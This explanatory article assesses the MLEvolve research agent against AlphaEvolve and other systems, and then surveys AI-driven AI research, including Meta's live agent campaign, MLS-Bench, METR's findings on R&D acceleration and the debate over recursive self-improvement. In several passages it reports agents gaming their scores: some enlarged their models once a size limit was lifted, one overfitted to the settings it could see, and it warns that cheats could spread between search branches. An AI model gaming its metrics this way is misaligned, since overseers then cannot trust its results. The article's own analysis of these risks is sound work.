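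*ScienceFlow*, the paper on Huawei's agent, includes results from more systems on three other problems. On circle packing, ThetaEvolve had already reached 2.6359830774 in 2025 using a language model of only eight billion weights, just ahead of MLEvolve's 2.6359830395. ScienceFlow later reached 2.6359830849. Differences this small mean little, because they can depend on how much overlap a checker tolerates as rounding error.

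Huawei's ScienceFlow matched MLEvolve's score to 12 decimal places on the ratio of longest to shortest distance among 16 points. The MLEvolve paper doesn't include its arrangement of points, but Huawei's team rechecked ScienceFlow's saved solutions, so the match is good evidence that MLEvolve's score is genuine.

On the uncertainty inequality, a problem from the mathematics of waves and frequencies, AlphaEvolve, FM Agent and MLEvolve all reached 0.3520991044, differing only in later digits. In August 2026, ScienceFlow lowered the value to 0.3433, a 2.5% improvement, which shows that systems can agree closely without having found the best possible value.

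### An unequal contest

Du and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier publications, so the systems weren't tested under the same conditions. AlphaEvolve got its original results with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, while MLEvolve used the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model probably helped, since Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models.

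AlphaEvolve may have had the advantage of more attempts. Novikov and colleagues describe a typical run as needing thousands of responses from the language model, and they could spread the scoring across many machines. MLEvolve had its usual limits of 500 steps, 12 hours and one H200. Du and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each problem, so it isn't clear whether the scores are typical or the best of several tries.

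A stronger language model doesn't guarantee a better score. According to Lin and Li, SimpleTES got its result on sums and differences using gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If SimpleTES also used gpt-oss-120b on the other problems, it beat MLEvolve on three of them with a weaker model. SimpleTES's search method or a larger number of attempts could explain that.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), a paper on another open-source agent, reports a fairer test. It compares CodeEvolve with OpenEvolve and a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, using matching settings and budgets, and CodeEvolve did better than both on six of nine problems. A similar test against AlphaEvolve may now be possible because, according to Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius, the company has made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers. Both systems would need to use the same language model and the same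 number of attempts.

### Does this show that MLEvolve works beyond Kaggle?

The results show that MLEvolve can handle tasks with no dataset and no predictive model to train. Although its developers built it for Kaggle, it produced competitive answers in geometry, number theory and analysis. It improved on AlphaEvolve's original scores on 12 problems, not counting the doubtful 1.190 and the tie on Heilbronn triangles.

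Du and colleagues go further and conclude that their "self-evolving mechanism" carries over to mathematics. But they ran no ablations on these problems, so nobody knows whether the memory or the links between branches helped, or whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done as well in a simpler loop. MLEvolve's prepared list of predictive models can hardly have helped with packing circles.

Beating AlphaEvolve's 2025 scores has also become fairly common, so they are now a modest standard for judging a new design. CodeEvolve matched or beat them on five of nine problems, and at least four systems besides MLEvolve have done so on circle packing.

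All 15 problems still resemble a Kaggle contest in that a program can score every attempt. Lin and Li's work on C shows a limit of that approach. SimpleTES calculates C from a complete list of the numbers in a set, so the computer's memory limits how large a set it can try. Lin and Li instead had Hyra, a research agent from Tencent, propose constructions with supporting arguments in ordinary language, and another language model judged which ones looked promising.

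After about 24 hours, Hyra had produced the family of sets behind their proof. For any positive even number K, the family includes a set with C above 2K/(K + 3). When K is 6, C is above 1.33, but the set has about 10<sup>190</sup> members, too many for any computer to list. The researchers checked the proof themselves and also produced a version that a computer can verify. MLEvolve needs a numerical score from each program it runs, so it has no comparable way to judge a proof.

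Someone also has to turn a mathematical question into a scoring program before a search can start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes specialists spending many months refining their goals and finding hidden constraints before the system produced valid solutions. Du and colleagues began with problems that AlphaEvolve's developers and their mathematical advisers had already put into a suitable form.

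## What does it show about AI doing AI research?

AI research includes several kinds of work. The most routine is tuning, in which the researcher tries to raise the score on a task and metric that someone else has set. Inventing a method is harder, because a new training rule or network design has to keep working on data its inventor never tried. Researchers can also improve the tools and AI systems that do the research, which makes their later work faster.

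MLEvolve's results are evidence that AI can tune a program for a given task. Du and colleagues define the system's goal as finding the program that scores highest on the task's evaluation. The search can rewrite the program in any way, but the task and the evaluation stay fixed. For example, when MLEvolve added a second image network to its retina program, it combined two published networks to suit one dataset. The run didn't test whether the combination would help with X-rays or photographs of skin.

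The benchmark also limits what a high medal rate can show. According to *FML-bench*, MLE-bench emphasizes managing data, running experiments and formatting submissions, which may distract from understanding machine learning itself. But companies need that work too, and several have tried similar agents on live products.

### A live test at Meta

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes how a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, spent 31 days trying to improve a predictive model in a Meta search service that handles over a billion requests a day. The predictive model ranks the suggestions that appear when someone taps the search bar, before they type anything.

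In each round, the agent looked for ideas in the company's code and in published papers, chose seven changes and wrote the code for all seven in parallel. Each version then trained on 64 GPUs, and a typical run took three and a half hours from submission to result. The agent completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 of the changes.

Engineers reviewed the final model and tested it on live traffic for more than a week. Searches rose by 0.23% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%), but suggestions took longer to appear. The agent's metric covered only the quality of the predictions, so slower suggestions did not lower its score.

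Some of the 325 accepted changes may have passed only by chance. With each batch, the engineers ran a "variance probe" to measure how much the score varies by chance. A change had to beat the probe by 0.0005, the average difference among earlier probes. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one in five useless changes would still pass. Li and colleagues say the acceptances should count only as search decisions. The agent reversed one of them after 18 later experiments showed that the change did harm.

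Much of the gain came from tuning. Four of the ten largest contributions, including the top two, changed numerical settings in training, such as how heavily one kind of error counts. These four accounted for about half of the ten changes' combined gain. The other six changed the network's structure, for example by adding a learned gate that controls how much information passes through. Several of these ideas were new to the team, but the agent had found them in published work rather than inventing them.

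Meta's campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours, while all 225 of MLEvolve's benchmark runs combined used at most 2,700. A single experiment at Meta took as much GPU time as about 21 complete MLEvolve runs, although the types of GPU may differ. A search that needs hundreds of attempts is much easier to justify for a Kaggle competition than for a product of this size.

### What engineers kept for themselves

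At Meta, the agent ran experiments without waiting for permission between them, but engineers set the objective, redirected the search when it stalled and decided what to put online. In an earlier version of the system, the agent tried eight changes in a row to the training algorithm's settings and all of them failed, so the engineers told it to work on the network's structure. MLEvolve has automatic rules for stalled branches, but they only change what the language model reads, and none of them would flag a whole line of research as a waste of time.

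Other companies have divided the work in similar ways. *AutoLR* (2026) describes agents that completed 1,586 evaluations for two recommendation feeds. Engineers chose which candidates to test on users, and people kept control of the live tests and the full release. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a system with an interactive mode that pauses for a person at four points: choosing an idea, reviewing the code, starting the training and reviewing the results. The system also has an autonomous mode that skips all four pauses.

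How much direction agents need depends on the size of the change. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), one agent wrote programs for a recommendation system and another criticized its direction. In response to one criticism, the first agent started using information about indirect connections in the data. In three rounds, the share of relevant items that appeared among the first six recommendations rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, and later work based on the same idea raised it to 6.90%. So software can sometimes prompt a new approach. The paper still concludes that agents optimize well within an approach but need outside direction to change it, and that people still have to direct programs of work that span several runs.

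### Errors that don't crash

A long unattended run also gives mistakes time to build up, especially those that make a model slightly worse without crashing the program.

The agents in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* had this problem. A separate agent, the Code Fixer, reads each program before it runs. In its first deployment, it corrected 14 hidden bugs in one pass. Three involved training on several GPUs at once, and two involved how the program distributed data among them. Some such bugs waste computing time without stopping the program, so an ordinary syntax check wouldn't find them.

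*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) reports a broader test, on general software. Across 11 language models, agents completed an average of 60.7% of their tasks but anticipated a defect that surfaced later only 14.8% of the time. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks, 92.0%, but anticipated a later defect only 20.8% of the time. Agents that write code that passes its tests can therefore still overlook defects the tests miss.

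This matters for MLEvolve because its reviewers run on the same language model as its programmers. Its 100% rate of valid submissions shows that every final program ran and produced a correctly formatted file, but some of those programs could still contain mistakes that lowered their scores.

MLEvolve's candidate programs report their own scores, so two programs may use different tests. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* addresses this defect by adding a separate layer that gives every candidate the same test. Early in the search, the layer uses small trials, such as shorter training or less data, because thorough trials take too much compute to run on every candidate. It makes the trials more thorough as the search narrows, because small ones can favor a program that learns quickly at first and then stops improving.

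The researchers tried this on a Kaggle competition about predicting the air pressure inside a ventilator. One 12-hour run reached an average error of 0.1354, which they report as better than all earlier methods. A single run on one competition is weak evidence of how much the layer would help elsewhere, but it does show that the framework had room to improve and that people found the improvement.

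### Flawed metrics and copied cheats

Kaggle's organizers define success as a score on hidden test answers, so a better score is by definition a better result. In a company, the metric is a proxy for the real goal, and a search can improve the metric without achieving that goal.

The first version of Meta's system tried to improve predictions of which suggestions people would click. Its metric gave too much credit for easy cases, in which people were plainly heading for a particular destination, and gains on it didn't reliably carry over to the live service. Meta's engineers diagnosed the problem and wrote a new objective. It gave a weight of 0.3 to predicting clicks and 0.7 to predicting what people did afterward, because the second measure had matched earlier live test results more closely.

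The new objective still has limits, because more searches could mean that people found the service more useful or that some had to search again. The other engagement measures leaned positive, which makes the first explanation more likely.

*EvoRank* (2026), a paper on using language models to improve search rankings, sensibly recommends that a team first measure how noisy its evaluation is, then build one improvement by hand to check that gains larger than the noise are possible, and only then start the automated search. It also recommends a final audit on data that the search never used, to determine which gains are real. Anyone who used MLEvolve on private data would have to set up such an audit.

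Another danger is that if one agent earns a high score by cheating, other agents that read its work may copy the cheat.

In MLEvolve, a stalled branch can borrow code from high-scoring programs in other branches, so a data leak that the leakage check missed could spread with the code. Nobody appears to have shown that MLEvolve spreads cheats, or that it has done harm by optimizing a bad metric.

### Can agents invent methods?

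*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 tasks to test whether AI can go beyond tuning and create new machine learning methods. The tasks cover 12 fields, from language models to robotics and weather prediction. In its comparison of existing benchmarks, the paper marks MLE-bench as testing neither the creation of new methods nor whether a method works in more than one setting.

Each task isolates one part of a system. For example, an agent might have to design a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. It can edit the optimizer but not the batch size, the length of training or the code that computes the score. The researchers also limit the size of the trained model, since a bigger model often scores better without any new idea. When they removed this limit as a test, some agents made their models bigger, and a few of those submissions beat the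 best human method.

The agent starts with full code for at least three strong human methods, so it can't beat the best one just by copying it. The agent's own method then has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The score for a task is the geometric mean across settings, which is lower when results are uneven. Scores of 80, 80 and 10 in three settings have an ordinary average of about 57, but their geometric mean is the cube root of 80 × 80 × 10, or 40. By contrast, MLEvolve's second image network had to help in only one setting.

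Lyu and colleagues gave each agent up to 20 actions, including three tests:

| Language model | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |

The human score is below 50 because different methods are often best on different measures or in different settings.

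The best agent scored 6.6 points below the human methods on average, but the gap varied by area. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human methods in robotics and in optimization and theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model MLEvolve used to achieve its medal rate, beat them in optimization and theory and in deep learning, and matched them in language models. It did much worse in causal reasoning, scoring 25.8 to their 47.6.

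These models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. The benchmark is still in use. *JANUS* (2026), an October paper on a system for long research projects, takes its main test from a 30-task version of MLS-Bench.

#### Where the agents went wrong

Experts who read the submissions found that most combined parts of the human methods the agents had seen and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why these components should help. MLEvolve's best-documented improvements are also combinations. A good combination can win gold on Kaggle, but it wouldn't count for much as a new method.

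Longer searches brought limited gains. Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro take many more samples and run many more rounds of experiments on some of the quicker tasks. Scores on the simpler tasks rose but soon leveled off, and scores on a harder deep learning task stayed below that of the best human method.

The researchers also ran OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave it access to only two of the three settings. Its scores on those two held steady or rose, while its score on the hidden one fell, because the search had fitted its method to the visible settings. This is the paper's most directly relevant result for MLEvolve, which also uses an automated search with the same language model and receives one validation score per program. Nobody seems to have run MLEvolve on MLS-Bench, so it isn't clear whether its memory and links between branches would make a difference.

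Another experiment tested how agents use a limited computing budget. On five tasks about training language models, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-size tests with an equal amount of computing time, which each agent could divide up as it liked. An agent could try an idea on a model with 51 million weights before testing it on one with 345 million. Most of the agents did worse with this option, although human researchers usually work this way. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its budget and did worse.

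MLEvolve avoids most of this problem because its developers wrote the timetable. The system never has to judge whether a small experiment predicts a large one, or whether the evidence for an idea is strong enough to stop looking. Giving an agent web search or detailed explanations of the human methods helped only modestly, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

### Improving the system that does the research

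So far, people have made most of the improvements to agents like MLEvolve. For example, Meta's engineers improved their system by shortening the prompts, listing failed ideas and running experiments in parallel. Between the first and second versions, which used the same language model, the share of malformed code edits fell from 33.8% to 0.8%, and the share of accepted experiments rose from 15.6% to 29.6%. The acceptance rates aren't strictly comparable, because the engineers also changed the objective.

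*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) reports on an agent that does part of this work itself. It improves a language model after its initial training, which is called post-training. It can also revise its own framework, including how it measures progress. For example, if a test has become too easy, the agent can make it harder or look at related skills to find weaknesses it had missed.

To see whether these revisions helped, the researchers sorted failed attempts into six types. Five became much less common after the agent had revised its framework:

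- misjudging what the model was bad at
- using contaminated data
- repeating earlier exploration
- skipping validation
- stopping too early

The sixth, runaway output, fell only slightly because it comes mostly from the underlying language model. The pattern was the same with GLM-5.2 and with Claude Opus 4.8 running the system, so the gain came from the framework.

MLEvolve can't do this because its framework never changes. If its leakage check missed one kind of error in 50 competitions, it would miss the same kind in the 51st.

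### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks research ability mainly through time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

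The results were weaker where success is harder to check. In one test that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure. Meta's engineers kept that work for themselves, and Kaggle's organizers do it for MLEvolve.

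AI companies also test for this kind of ability, because a sudden acceleration in AI research would make their other safety plans harder to follow. Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk was low relied on its own suites of research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Monitoring and surveys can detect changes that a Kaggle score can't, such as researchers finishing projects sooner.

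Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study METR did in the fall. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

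Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covers models from July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

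### Recursive self-improvement or a bounded tool?

Some commentators think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make ever better AI systems, is close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts it less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if overall progress doubles in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half and only the methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

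Better methods, in turn, require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of each. Tripling output with no extra computing power then takes nine times as much work. Cotra also expects new ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and settles on a speedup of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff report about 12. As Cotra says, the estimate is very uncertain, and it depends on assumptions about how work and computing power combine.

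In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds METR's results strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. For that acceleration to continue, a better model has to supply more research work, the added work has to produce more research despite limited computing power, and the added research has to produce a better model.

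Meta's campaign shows how the middle step can fail. The agent could write seven changes at once, but testing each one took hours on 64 GPUs. It found its best model well before the end of the 31 days, and the remaining experiments didn't improve on it. Li and colleagues conclude that more computing power doesn't help once a search has used up the ideas it can reach.

MLEvolve is better described as a bounded tool. A stronger language model would probably win more medals with it, which resembles the first step in Davidson's loop. But the loop stops there, because MLEvolve produces programs that grade retinal images or recognize birds, and these don't make Gemini a better researcher.

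MLEvolve can be seen as a step toward recursive self-improvement because its search doesn't depend on what the programs do. Someone could have it train a language model, with skill at machine learning engineering as the metric, and then use the trained model to run the next search. Each candidate would need far more compute than a share of one GPU for 12 hours, and a flaw in the metric would carry over into the next round. Members of the same group trained such a model in their later work on MLExpert, but they chose the data, designed the rewards and started each stage themselves.
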